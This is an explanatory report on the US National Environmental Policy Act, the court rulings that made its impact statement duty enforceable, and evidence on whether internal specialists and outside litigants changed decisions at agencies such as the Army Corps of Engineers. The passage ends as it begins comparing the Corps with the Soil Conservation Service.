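# Internal advocates and agency learning under impact assessment mandates

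## What the environmental impact statement law required of agencies

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is a federal law, in force since 1 January 1970, that requires government agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions beforehand and publish the findings. The full version of the study is called an environmental impact statement (EIS). NEPA imposes an assessment duty, which is a legal duty to study and record likely harms before acting but does not itself forbid the action. A substantive standard, by contrast, limits what an organisation may do, however carefully it has prepared the decision. Macbeth, in *The National Environmental Policy Act After Five Years* (1975), pointed out that the clean air and clean water laws of the same period set substantive standards for pollution and that NEPA has none. Even so, more than twenty states had copied NEPA by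 then.

Observers soon credited NEPA with changing what some agencies built. On its face, the law gave agencies little reason to change a project, since they could describe the damage and go ahead. In *NEPA in Practice*, Andrews (1976) estimated that agencies produced about 6,000 statements in the first years, and reported that they had halted some projects, altered others slightly or substantially, and studied still others far more carefully before proceeding. Most of the changes were to a project's design, and some were to its site. Where the harm came from the type of project itself, such as a dam, a highway or a nuclear power plant, Andrews saw little shift in priorities beyond what budgets and politics explained. The effect was modest, though larger than one would expect from a requirement to describe damage, and its size is hard to judge because Andrews gives no count of altered projects.

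### Section 102

Section 101 of the act, titled *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* in the U.S. Code, commits the government to "use all practicable means" to protect the environment, so far as other essential considerations of national policy allow. Senator Henry Jackson, the principal sponsor, doubted that a declaration would accomplish much by itself and described the procedures in section 102 as "action-forcing".

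Three of those procedures matter most here. Agencies must take a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach" to planning and decisions that combines the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "environmental design arts". They must develop methods for giving appropriate weight to environmental values not yet quantified, alongside economic and technical considerations. For every major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", the responsible official must produce a "detailed statement".

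Under the 1970 wording, the statement had to cover the environmental impact of the action, the adverse effects the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, the alternatives, the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. Congress reworded parts of this in 2023. Before finishing the statement, the official had to consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise or legal authority. The statement and the other agencies' comments then went to the President, the public, and the agency's own reviewers along with the proposal.

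NEPA called for an interdisciplinary approach but did not specify whom agencies should hire. An agency could hardly predict a reservoir's effect on trout without someone who knew about trout, but that person could be a new employee, a borrowed one or an engineer with a new title. Judges also had the least to do with this part of the law. Anderson (1973), in *NEPA and Federal Decision Making*, counted 149 separate litigations in three years, and most of the rulings dealt with the detailed statement. Anderson thought that the clauses on interdisciplinary work and new methods required a qualitative change in how agencies made decisions, and that courts might find such a change difficult to enforce. Andrews found that agencies, too, put nearly all their effort into the statement, and that most of their internal guidelines did not even require them to name its individual authors or give the credentials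 of the experts behind its predictions.

### Three levels of review

Most federal actions are too small to need an EIS. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that NEPA created, issued regulations in 1978 that sorted agency actions into three levels of review. Congress later wrote these levels into NEPA, and the Council withdrew its regulations in 2025.

The lowest level of review is the categorical exclusion, which covers classes of action that an agency has found do not normally have significant effects. The *Regulatory Tracker* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program gives routine maintenance as an example. Some agencies require only an administrator's approval to use an exclusion, while others require a written explanation. The next level is the environmental assessment, a shorter study than the environmental impact statement (EIS). The current statute,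 which FindLaw reproduces, requires an assessment when the agency expects no significant effect or does not know whether the effect is significant, unless an exclusion applies. The assessment leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or to a decision to prepare an EIS, the third and fullest level.

An agency can avoid a full statement by changing a project until its harms fall below the threshold, then recording a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact. In *The National Environmental Policy Act Shouldn't Make Decisions Any Harder*, MacDonald and Farley (2014) draw on their experience at Washington State's transport department. They think these mitigated findings have arguably served the law's purposes, but are less sure that the widespread use of exclusions has. But an agency can't simply declare its project harmless. Anderson recounts that in the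 early 1970s the federal appeals court in New York refused to accept a perfunctory explanation for skipping an EIS and wanted a written account of how the agency had reached its conclusion.

### How the duty became enforceable

NEPA has no provision for lawsuits, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which courts review federal agencies. In 1970 nobody knew how seriously judges would take the new duty, and many agencies treated it as optional. Macbeth, a former lawyer for the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, described agency after agency arguing that the act did not cover it or that somebody else could do the work. The Army Corps of Engineers had to develop permits at the time for about 20,000 discharges into American rivers and streams, but it took no significant steps to apply NEPA to them until a court ordered it to comply.

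In July 1971, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, issued an influential early ruling on NEPA in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, had new NEPA rules that required its staff to write an environmental statement for each plant and send it with the application to a hearing board. But the board would consider environmental issues only if a party to the hearing raised them. The rules also barred anyone from raising non-radiological environmental issues at hearings announced before March 1971, fourteen months after the act took effect.

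Judge Skelly Wright rejected both arrangements. He reasoned that the requirement would have no purpose if "accompany" meant only passing unopened folders from desk to desk. The duty applied to "agencies as a whole, not only to their professional staffs", so the people who decided had to weigh what the staff had written. The court thought it unrealistic for the commission to assume that an outsider would speak up whenever the staff missed a serious harm, because a challenger needs information, energy and money. It concluded that Section 102 "creates judicially enforceable duties" and that courts had to reverse a decision if the agency had not weighed environmental factors case by case, fully and in good faith.

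To judge whether an agency acted in good faith and did its duty, courts rely on the administrative record, the documents behind a decision. In a ruling that Anderson quotes, another appeals court told a federal law-enforcement agency to "explicate fully its course of inquiry, its analysis, and its reasoning". The EIS became an important part of the record. It described the harms in the agency's own words, and opponents could compare it with what the agency then did.

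Courts also ruled on who could write the statements. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed hydroelectric dams and power lines, wanted licence applicants to draft them. In 1972 the New York appeals court refused to allow this, reasoning that an applicant's statement would probably rest on self-serving assumptions. The Federal Highway Administration was more successful for a few years in leaving the drafting to others. In August 1975 Congress settled the question partly in its favour by letting state agencies prepare statements for projects funded by federal grants, provided that a federal official guided and independently evaluated the work. Elsewhere, an agency that could not leave the statement to a permit applicant needed its own staff who could write one.

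### What courts cannot order

In *Calvert Cliffs'*, Judge Wright wrote that a court "probably" could not reverse an agency's decision on its merits unless the agency had struck the balance arbitrarily or had clearly given the environment too little weight. Environmental lawyers spent the 1970s trying to use that exception. *Charting the Boundaries of NEPA's Substantive Mandate* (1980), a legal commentary, found no plaintiff who had won on such a claim.

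The U.S. Supreme Court case *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council, Inc. v. Karlen* (1980) prompted the commentary. New York City wanted to build a 160-unit block of low-income housing on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development had approved the plan. Neighbours objected that this would concentrate poor households in one small area, which the courts treated as an environmental effect. The department did not have to prepare an EIS, but an appeals court made it study alternatives. The department conceded in its report that another site would be better in terms of social environmental impact, but rejected that site because moving the project there would delay it by two years. The appeals court held that delay could not override the environmental factors. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument, ruling that a court has no further role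 under NEPA once an agency has considered the environmental consequences. By then the lawsuit had lasted more than eight years.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that this reduced judges to the "essentially mindless task" of checking that an agency had considered factors it might already have decided to ignore. The majority answered in a footnote that the appeals court had faulted how the agency weighed the factors but had never found its choice arbitrary. A decision that is irrational on its own record can therefore still be challenged, and the government conceded that giving environmental values little or no weight might be arbitrary. But a court may not tell the agency how much weight to give those values.

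The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule most bluntly in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute that also shows how an environmental impact statement (EIS) is prepared. In 1978 a company asked the Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Service produced an EIS of almost 150 pages, with twelve appendices, comparing five levels of development that ranged from none to sixteen lifts and 10,500 skiers. It considered 75 animal species and predicted that 31 would decline and that two, the pine marten and the nesting goshawk, would vanish from the site. The state's game department warned that the mule deer herd could shrink by more than half. The Service estimated a possible 15 per cent decline, but summarised the state's view in the same document. In 1984 the Regional Forester approved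 a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, and told the local forest supervisor to find ways of limiting the damage.

Opponents appealed within the agency, lost, and sued. An appeals court held that the Service needed a worked-out plan for reducing the harm before granting the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing "15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the deer, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

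Similar positions existed in every agency that had to write these statements. The Regional Forester was a line officer, a manager with authority to approve a project. Forest supervisors and district rangers, who rank lower, are also line officers. Estimating the loss of deer is work for an internal specialist, an employee hired or assigned to carry out the assessment, such as a wildlife biologist. The Methow Valley Citizens Council and its allies were outside litigants, people or groups outside the organisation with the legal right to challenge its assessment in court.

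### Three agencies that built and sold things

Before 1970, the line officers in the agencies that dammed rivers and cut timber came from a narrow range of professions, and the people who wanted the agencies' products were well organised.

The Army Corps of Engineers dredged harbours and shipping channels and built locks, levees and flood-control dams across the country. Army officers trained as engineers commanded its districts and oversaw a large civilian staff of civil engineers. Because Congress authorised its larger projects individually, the Corps' most important clients were members of Congress and the ports, barge companies, towns and riverside landowners who asked them for projects.

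The Forest Service, a part of the Department of Agriculture run by foresters, managed the national forests and sold their standing timber to private companies. Its clients were the timber companies and mill towns, the ranchers who grazed stock on forest land, and the rural counties that received a quarter of its revenue. A 1960 law already instructed it to manage the forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife and fish together so, as Macbeth noted, it could claim to have had an environmental mandate before NEPA. That law largely left the balance among these purposes to the foresters' judgement.

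The Bureau of Reclamation, in the Department of the Interior, built dams and canals that supplied irrigation water and hydroelectric power in the arid West. Civil engineers dominated it as well. Irrigation districts and power customers depended on its projects, and western members of Congress defended its budget.

Anderson expected agencies like these to decide doubtful cases in favour of the missions Congress had first given them, and feared that NEPA might yield nothing better than an "archive of disregarded assessments". That was a sensible forecast on a plain reading of the law. But the Supreme Court called NEPA's procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision" in the same opinion that allowed the Forest Service to accept the loss of every deer. The Court reasoned that a statement focuses the agency's attention on harms it might otherwise overlook, and that publishing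 it brings comment and pressure from outside.

The first reason depends on managers reading the statements. Douglas MacDonald, the senior author in MacDonald and Farley, became Washington State's transport secretary in 2001 and tried to read one, without success. The staff found the attempt extraordinary. Lawyers at the Federal Highway Administration thought the document's audience was a district court judge. This is one official's memory of one department, three decades after the law passed, and Corps colonels may have been more diligent readers in 1975. But his account makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to information reaching the person in charge. A line officer may lawfully override everything in an EIS and may never open it. To explain how the duty to prepare one could still change decisions, the political scientist Serge Taylor looked to the specialists who prepared the statements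 and the outsiders who could sue over them.

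## The argument: specialists inside, litigants outside

Most early writing on NEPA came from lawyers, and five years after the law passed, Andrews noted in *Agency Responses to NEPA* that few studies had looked at how the agencies responded to it. Taylor (1984), in *Making Bureaucracies Think*, set out to explain how environmental review had changed outcomes at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Taylor argued that NEPA worked mainly through people. The duty to write environmental impact statements brought specialists with unfamiliar values into the agencies, and outsiders who could sue gave managers a reason to listen to those specialists.

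### Six links

The argument runs as a chain, and each link depends on the ones before it:

1. The assessment duty creates work that the existing staff cannot do, so the agency creates posts.
2. People with different training fill the posts, and they bring different values with them.
3. These specialists gain a place in project planning, early enough for a design to change.
4. Outsiders read the administrative record and can sue if it is inadequate.
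5. Managers bargain with the specialists, because an objection that nobody has answered could lose the case.
6. After enough of these bargains the agency's habits change, and its staff deal with the neglected harm without anyone having to threaten them.

Congress made each agency assess its own projects rather than setting up one central office to assess them all. Doremus (2011), in *Through Another's Eyes*, credits that arrangement with diversifying agency staff and giving environmental concerns at least a voice in every federal agency.

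Whether the new voice differs from the manager's depends on whom the agency hires. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, gives the example of a dam-building agency whose civil engineers know how to build large structures and may give little weight to the damage. If NEPA makes the agency study fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish. This is a reasonable guess about their motives. Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976) draw on organisation theory in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making* to make the related point that officials' training, experience and values bias which options they look for. An internal advocate is a specialist inside the organisation who presses it to give more weight to the value under assessment. Some specialists never become advocates, such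 as a biologist who only fills in species lists.

Taylor thought that neither the insiders nor the outsiders could succeed alone. A biologist with no outside support has only arguments, which the line officer may lawfully override. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that bureaucracies resist radical change, so the pressure to take a broader view has to come from outside, through the courts. Outsiders give specialists leverage, meaning the ability to change a decision because ignoring the specialist would have bad consequences for the manager.

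Outsiders with no allies inside an agency can threaten it, but they often hear of a project late and have to work from what the agency wrote down. Doremus adds that cost and lack of expertise keep most of the public from reviewing statements effectively. Her main case is the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil well fifty miles off Louisiana blew out and released nearly five million barrels. The Minerals Management Service, which leased the sea floor, had published a statement on its leasing programme in 2007. The statement estimated the effects of spills from past average sizes (1,500 barrels for a platform, 4,600 for a pipeline and 5,300 for a tanker) and assumed that oil from a deepwater spill would not reach the coast. Several outside government bodies reviewed the agency's analysis, and none warned of an uncontrolled blowout. They were not litigants, but a litigant would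 have started from the same document.

Taylor's evidence is limited. It comes from two agencies that suit the theory well, since both did visible damage to the landscape and attracted many lawsuits. NEPA also took effect for every federal agency on the same day, so there was no comparable agency without the duty to set beside them. The study can therefore show each step of the argument happening in particular places, but not how often all the steps occur together, or how much would have changed anyway in a decade when the environmental movement was growing fast. Caldwell (1976) had already claimed in *The National Environmental Policy Act* that the law altered how agencies decide, but Taylor's study is more independent because Caldwell had helped to design the law and Taylor had no such stake in it.

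### The price of ignoring a specialist

A small inequality makes it easier to see what a specialist's leverage depends on. It is this report's own illustration, not Taylor's, and the numbers are invented. A manager accepts a change to a project if

C < p × Δq × D

Here C is the cost of the change and p is the chance that someone sues. Δq is the rise in the chance of losing the suit if the specialist's objection goes unanswered, and D is the cost of the delay a loss would cause.

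Suppose a biologist wants to move a planned road away from a spawning stream, at a cost of $900,000. Local opponents are well organised, so p is 0.3. Leaving the objection unanswered would raise the chance of losing by 40 percentage points, so Δq is 0.4, and a loss would cost $10 million in delay. The right-hand side comes to $1.2 million, which is more than the cost of moving the road, so the manager moves it. If the same road were planned in a county where hardly anyone would sue, with p at 0.02, the right-hand side would fall to $80,000 and the manager would keep the original route, even though the harm to the fish and the biologist's evidence would be the same.

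The specialist has some control over these quantities. A written objection raises Δq because a judge may find it in the record, while a remark in the corridor leaves Δq unchanged. If an environmental group hears about the objection, p also rises.

The formula also ignores delay caused by the process itself, whoever wins in court. Friesema and Culhane (1976), in *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, describe a scenic road in northern New Mexico whose sponsors spent years preparing statements and defending lawsuits. Meanwhile, inflation drove up the cost, the state refused to put in more money, and the project died.

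But a more serious complication reduces the specialist's leverage, because a manager can answer an objection with more analysis instead of changing the project. As the Sandy Butte case showed, courts ask whether the agency considered the harm. If another $50,000 of analysis would remove the same legal risk, a manager who cares only about litigation has no reason to spend $900,000 on the road. The inequality therefore sets an upper limit on what a specialist can win, and the actual amount may be far lower.

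But a full written answer has drawbacks too, because the agency has to admit in its own words that the road will ruin the stream, and people other than judges read the admission. Friesema and Culhane describe an Idaho case in which the Soil Conservation Service, a farm agency that built small dams, dismissed comments that its project would leave too little water in a trout stream. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to grant the project a right-of-way, took the comments seriously and made its permit conditional on keeping the trout fishery, and the project collapsed.

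### The simpler explanation: better information

Perhaps agencies did harm because they didn't know they were doing it, and stopped when they found out. This rival explanation doesn't require lawsuits or specialists with unusual values.

The law's sponsors partly believed that agencies harmed the environment because they lacked information. Dreyfus had worked for Senator Jackson's committee while it drafted NEPA, and his account with Ingram, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1976), quotes the conservationist Laurance Rockefeller. He complained to a congressional meeting in 1968 that officials knew the dollar benefits of flood control or irrigation precisely but that "no one can tell us" the long-term environmental costs. Yet Dreyfus and Ingram also report a complaint from conservationists that department secretaries had muzzled the Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service in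 earlier fights over dams. If that was right, some people in the government knew about the damage but weren't heard. The sponsors added the statement requirement because they expected indifference or outright hostility from the administration, which suggests they didn't see missing facts as the only problem. Biber likewise calls the information account perhaps naive, because an agency that doesn't value fish may treat a report about fish as useless paperwork.

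The two explanations predict different things. If new information leads managers to change projects, the largest changes should follow the largest surprises. A good report from a hired consultant should change a project as much as one from a colleague inside the agency, and the chance of a lawsuit should hardly matter.

On Taylor's account, an agency may alter a project over a harm everybody already knew about, once a specialist has written it down and an outsider might sue. If the account is right, many changes should happen while the design is still in draft, before the manager has a finished statement to read. Equally well-studied projects should turn out differently where opponents are better organised or where the specialist takes part in planning meetings. If courts stopped hearing these cases, specialists should lose influence even if the studies continued as before, except where habits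 had already changed.

Information still matters in Taylor's chain, since specialists need findings to bargain with. Their authority could also come from sources other than lawsuits. The sociologist Wendy Espeland later traced the role of new methods of analysis in the Bureau of Reclamation's decision on Orme Dam in Arizona.

### Agency learning and how to recognise it

The chain ends in agency learning, a lasting change in what an agency considers and values by default. An agency has not learned if its managers move roads only to avoid lawsuits and would stop when the lawsuits stopped, whether they move one road or every road.

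This makes learning hard to observe. As long as the threat of lawsuits lasts, an agency that anticipates them behaves much like one that has come to care about fish. Friesema and Culhane noticed that agencies expecting objections added protective measures to their proposals, and even dropped some proposals before the public heard of them. They treated this as a classic case of "anticipated reactions", political scientists' term for adjusting to what others would do before they do it. Such behavior could be the beginning of a habit or a calculation that managers repeat for every project.

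The best test of whether an agency has learned is whether its managers keep accepting changes that cost more than p × Δq × D after the threat of litigation falls. A manager who spends $900,000 on moving the road when the legal risk justifies only $80,000 must have some other reason. While the threat persists, the available signs are weaker. They would include protective measures on projects too small to attract opponents, engineers who mention the stream before the biologist does, practices that outlast the people who started them, and design manuals that teach those practices to new engineers. A new environmental office or a longer impact statement would not count, since an agency can produce either purely for a judge.

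Even a lasting change may have a cause other than NEPA. Doremus explains that the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a substantive law, gives federal wildlife agencies something close to a veto over projects that would probably wipe out a listed species. A forest supervisor who protects a stream because of that veto may have learned nothing from NEPA.

### Poor science and useful politics

Friesema and Culhane, both political scientists, published eight years before Taylor. They had read several hundred impact statements and taken part as commentators in about 100 reviews, which covered projects in 30 states and involved 20 lead agencies.

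The impact statements they read were discouraging as science. They concentrated on social effects, where the typical statement did little more than assert that the project would bring jobs and income. For the New Mexico road, the federal Economic Development Administration mailed a questionnaire to local merchants and generalised from the five per cent who replied. It then multiplied a standard figure for daily tourist spending by the number of cars the road could hold. In a proposal for a ski development in California, the Forest Service made an arithmetic mistake that overstated demand by 600 per cent. A Corps statement listed cleaner air among the benefits of flooding a pine grove, because the trees gave off "noxious emissions".

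Friesema and Culhane blamed timing more than incompetence. Agencies wrote the impact statement late, after years of planning had committed their money and prestige to the project, so the document became a defence of the project.

They thought the process worked rather well as politics. They compared the people a sample of 28 Forest Service district rangers dealt with in 1973 with those who commented on the Service's statements that year. Timber companies and other development interests made up two-thirds of the rangers' contacts and 17 per cent of the comments. Environmentalists and conservationists made up 7 per cent of the contacts and a quarter of the comments. The Service sometimes highlighted a draft's weaknesses and prompted critics to write in, then cited environmental pressure to justify imposing tougher conditions on a developer.

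They estimated that, in about half the cases they took part in, agencies had changed their decisions to some degree. The statements rarely improved, and when they did, the decision was less likely to change. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the information account, which holds that better documents should lead to better decisions. It is consistent with a manager answering an objection by either improving the statement or changing the decision, whichever is easier. The estimate of one-half deserves some caution because it is two participants' judgement of their own influence, and "to some degree" could describe a wide range of changes.

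This evidence supports the outside half of Taylor's argument much better than the inside half. In most of the cases they describe, a commentator won by delaying the project or by persuading another body, such as a state governor or a second federal agency, and no internal specialist appears. However, they report that agencies had begun to hire people who shared at least some of their critics' values. They attribute this to the continuing threat from citizen groups and the courts, which suggests that lawsuits helped to create the specialists' posts as well as making managers listen to the people in them.

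### The charge of wasted effort

Sally Fairfax, who studied natural resource policy at Berkeley, was much harsher, charging in *A Disaster in the Environmental Movement* (1978) that NEPA had diverted effort into paperwork. The complaint was already familiar. Friesema and Culhane quote an environmental lawyer who said in 1974 that impact statements were "squandering massive amounts of time, talent, public and private moneys", often after the agency had made the basic decisions.

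Taylor's theory is exposed to this charge because the threat of a lawsuit, which is supposed to make managers listen, also makes them pad their documents. Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, observes that agencies protect themselves against challenges by substituting quantity for quality, and so produce large, expensive and uninformative documents. A biologist who spends the year protecting a statement against lawsuits has less time to argue about where the road should go. But a bad document can accompany a better project, as Friesema and Culhane found, so padded documents don't settle whether NEPA changed decisions. Showing a net loss would also require knowing what the same specialists and environmental groups would have achieved with the time, which nobody can observe directly.

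A year later Fairfax wrote more hopefully about what agencies could do from within. In *Debate within and debate without*, Fairfax and Andrews (1979; Barbara Andrews, not the Andrews who surveyed the early statements) examined how interpretations of the Mineral Leasing Act, which governs the leasing of coal and other minerals on federal land, changed under NEPA. The "prudent man rule" of their subtitle tests whether a sensible person would invest in developing a deposit, and the answer can change if the costs of protecting the land count as part of the investment. They concluded that environmental protection had advanced when the underlying premises of decisions changed, rather than through writing and reviewing statements. In their view, the debate inside an agency could fully reflect the range of opinion outside it, and reformers had relied too heavily on confrontation.

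This case supports the half of Taylor's argument about specialists inside the agency well. A changed premise is also closer to agency learning than any single altered project, because it governs every later decision of the same kind. The case is weaker evidence that insiders don't need litigants. Courts were enforcing NEPA vigorously when the reinterpretation took place, so the case cannot show how the internal debate would have gone without that enforcement.

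Changes of that kind may also be hard for the people who write impact statements to make. Miller and colleagues noted that broad policy often involves political bargaining far above the "middle-echelon civil servants" who prepare the statements. A specialist who can get a road rerouted may have no say in whether the agency should build roads at all. Opponents had challenged many individual highways by 1976, but nobody had used NEPA to evaluate the highway programme meaningfully.

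### Changing a project to escape the full statement

Karkkainen describes how NEPA can make projects less harmful without any internal advocate. The environmental impact statement acts as a "penalty default", a legal requirement unpleasant enough that agencies try to avoid it, which they do through mitigated findings of no significant impact. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* gives a practitioner's version, the "tourniquet effect". If only one or two harmful impacts would trigger a full statement, the project team reduces those impacts enough to avoid it, and the great majority of projects get through this way.

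The manager's calculation here differs from the one in the inequality. If a full statement would cost, say, $2 million in fees and delay, spending $900,000 to avoid it makes sense even if nobody at the agency cares about the stream. This still requires someone who knows which impact to reduce, and a risk of being sued if the agency simply skips the statement. But a specialist can do that job by finding the threshold and going no further, without wanting to protect anything.

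Karkkainen's route should therefore change projects close to the threshold, but only enough to get them under it. It does little to change a large dam, which will need a full statement whatever its designers do. Taylor's chain can still affect the dam, because the specialists and litigants can argue over the whole statement.

The avoidance route also has a weakness, which Karkkainen himself stresses. NEPA does not require agencies to monitor a project afterwards, so nothing ensures that the promised measures keep the harm below the threshold. Rawlins (2011), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, goes further and argues that mitigated FONSIs have degraded the law and the protection it offers. Biber points out that an agency may also avoid writing the statement by doing nothing, which can harm the environment when the abandoned work was, for instance, managing a forest to reduce fire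 risk.

Both routes produce less damaging projects, so counting the projects that became less damaging after 1970 can't distinguish between them. That requires evidence from inside an agency about who asked for a change and why the manager agreed to it.

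## Hiring new professions: the Army Corps of Engineers after 1970

In the early 1970s the Army Corps of Engineers had a staff of about 30,000 under some 250 officers. Civil engineers still dominated the Corps, although Andrews noted that other professions had become more prominent in the preceding years. Construction took 60 per cent of the Corps's $1.3 billion budget in 1971. Congress had authorised several hundred more projects but had not yet funded them.

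The Corps had a long record of taking on new kinds of work. It added hydroelectric dams in the 1930s and recreation facilities at its reservoirs from 1944 (Clark 2007, *River Restoration and Dam Removal in the American West*). By the mid-1970s only the Forest Service provided more recreation facilities. In at least one district, this recreation work gave the first environmental staff an existing section to join. A former employee of the Sacramento District recalled, in an interview published by the Corps, that the planning branch's recreation section became the environmental section in the early 1970s. Wildlife biologists, archaeologists and recreation specialists worked there.

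### From headquarters to the districts

Headquarters moved quickly, issuing *Environmental Guidelines for the Civil Works Program of the Corps of Engineers* in November 1970. The guidelines opened with a section on the need for "redirection" and then covered planning, design, construction and operation. The Corps also asked Congress for money and staff. Its director of civil works, Major General Frank Koisch, testified that until NEPA the Corps had lacked "the authority to spend money, time and effort in this field" beyond what its economic studies required. The assessment requirement therefore also gave managers who already wanted biologists the authority to pay for them.

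The chief of engineers, Lieutenant General Frederick Clarke, also set up an Environmental Advisory Board of outsiders. An official interviewed for *Engineer Memoirs*, the Corps' oral history series, remembered its members as strong advocates who were "not necessarily friends of the Corps". According to another interview in the series, some members wanted to discuss particular projects, but Clarke and a later chief, John Morris, skilfully kept them to general policy. Later members were more conservative, and the board lost some of its effect. The board may have changed how the chief thought, but because it avoided individual projects, it could give a district biologist little help with a dam.

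By the late 1970s the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers listed its environmental experts as biologists, geologists, hydrologists, recreation specialists, wildlife managers and environmental lawyers. The list gives no numbers, and it counts environmental experts generously, since dam builders had always needed geologists and hydrologists. The U.S. Army's *Earth Day 2024* (2024) puts environmental professionals at over 10 per cent of the Corps's workforce, including health physicists and environmental engineers.

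The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers did not always fill new posts with people from new professions. One veteran told the Corps that the water-quality specialists were technically good but less able to run operations, so people trained in hydrology usually ended up in charge of water quality too. The same veteran recalled that the chief assured division engineers the Corps was serious about the environment, but that the message was slow to reach the working level.

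A Corps project began with a request from a local sponsor, usually through a member of Congress. The district studied the problem and proposed a design. The division office and the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors, a review body in Washington, examined the design. The chief then sent a recommendation to Congress, which might authorise the project and pay for it years later. Specialists in a district's planning branch were well placed to influence a new project because they could join the study while engineers were still comparing designs.

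Much of their early work, however, concerned old projects. When NEPA took effect, the Corps had a backlog of 1,000 to 1,200 projects, and it ordered a statement for every one that still required a major federal action. By the end of 1971 it had submitted 435 statements. Andrews found many of them extremely superficial, but thought writing them forced people throughout the organisation to consider unfamiliar questions. A less impressed veteran told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the main effect was longer planning and more litigation.

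*Environmental Work*, a chapter in the Portland District's official history, describes a similar start in Oregon. The district complied with the new rules but showed little initiative, and still thought of itself as a builder of dams. Hiring fisheries biologists, wildlife biologists and others from outside engineering helped change that. This directly supports the claim that recruits bring different values, though it comes from an agency describing its own improvement.

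### Four tests of organisational change

The fullest study of the Corps in these years is *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), by the political scientists Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber. As Clark summarises it, they looked for four things:

1. new goals and guidelines;
2. reorganisation, including recruits with different training and values;
3. changes in what the agency actually produced;
4. decision-making open to outsiders.

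The Corps passed the first two tests. It had issued environmental rules early, sometimes going beyond what the White House council required, and by 1979 it had the staff and structure to apply them. On the third test, Mazmanian and Nienaber cited projects that Corps staff had delayed or modified because of NEPA between about 1973 and 1978, as well as new work on wastewater and on reducing flood damage without dams. They were least confident about the fourth test.

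New rules and offices are weak evidence of learning, so the third test matters most, but the available figures for it vary widely. Andrews surveyed the Corps's district engineers in October 1971. They reported that NEPA had some substantive effect on fewer than a fifth of the projects with impact statements, or about 6 per cent of all authorised projects. More than 60 per cent of the affected projects were only postponed, so the Corps had cancelled or significantly changed fewer than 8 per cent of the projects with statements.

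Several years later the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reported that it had modified a third of 500 projects that were under construction or about to be. Some of the increase is probably real, because the specialists had had more time and more of the designs were at a stage early enough to change. But "modified" can cover anything from moving a dam to replanting a riverbank, and the Corps was assessing its own performance.

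The Corps also quoted a 1976 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, which found that the Corps had dropped work on more than a dozen proposals because the NEPA process, "not litigation", had revealed serious environmental damage. It had paused eleven others until it finished the analysis. The Corps's review board in Washington had turned down more than half of the proposals it considered after 1902, but environmental damage could now be the reason for dropping a project. The absence of lawsuits in these cases fits the information explanation, but the Corps may instead have dropped projects because it expected to have to defend them in court.

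### Open planning in five districts

The fourth test concerned a Corps policy called open planning. In 1970 the chief told all offices to encourage the widest practical public participation in defining environmental goals. The Corps hoped that people who took part early would agree on a design, and that their agreement would speed the design's passage through Congress.

Mazmanian and Nienaber followed five projects, and only one went as the Corps had hoped. North of Berkeley, California, the San Francisco District worked with a local planning commission, residents and environmental groups on flood control for two creeks, and everyone involved supported the result. Near St Louis, repeated meetings did not reduce opposition to a levee, and the state and local governments abandoned it. In New Orleans, the Corps spent most of the 1960s planning a shipping channel through an established neighbourhood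 and held few public hearings. The channel would have displaced several hundred families, and in 1976 the executive branch told the Corps to start over. Around Cleveland, the Corps held more than sixty meetings about spraying treated wastewater on land outside the watershed. People living near that land refused to take another community's waste, and political leaders chose the least controversial alternative.

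The fifth project was on the Middle Fork of the Snoqualmie River, near Seattle, where winter floods damaged farms. The Seattle District began studying flood control under a 1960 authorisation, and by 1969 it had settled on a structural solution. Environmental groups asked to present their case to the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors, which travelled to Washington State to hear them. The board concluded that a structure might still be justified and recommended that the Corps continue.

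The groups then turned to the state's governor, who asked the Corps to study the problem again, this time jointly with state agencies. The Corps ran workshops, public meetings and citizen committees, and circulated a brochure that set out the options. By 1973 it had eleven proposals, each with supporters and opponents. In 1977 a new governor asked it to start again, and seventeen years after the authorisation the Corps had built nothing.

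In the much-studied Snoqualmie case, outsiders raised the objection, and it mattered because a governor adopted it. The Corps's own review board had heard the same objection and let the project go ahead. Neither a biologist inside the Corps nor a judge decided the outcome. The case therefore resembles the ones that Friesema and Culhane described, in which critics won by recruiting another government body. It doesn't support Taylor's argument, which requires examples of a specialist's objection carrying weight inside the agency.

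Clark reports that Mazmanian and Nienaber saw the Corps's commitment to open planning weaken after 1974, once the Corps realised that this approach did not guarantee agreement or support for its preferred designs. They thought the Corps would adopt open planning everywhere only if outside pressure returned, like that of the late 1960s and early 1970s. By then the specialists had permanent posts, but the openness that gave them allies, by letting outsiders learn about projects early, depended much more on the mood of the Corps's leaders.

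### The same duty at the Soil Conservation Service

Andrews compared the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service, which dammed and straightened smaller streams. The two agencies did similar work and had backlogs of similar size, which makes the comparison useful. The Service had about 15,000 staff from a mix of resource professions, and conservation was its historic mission, so it seemed the natural leader in applying the new law.

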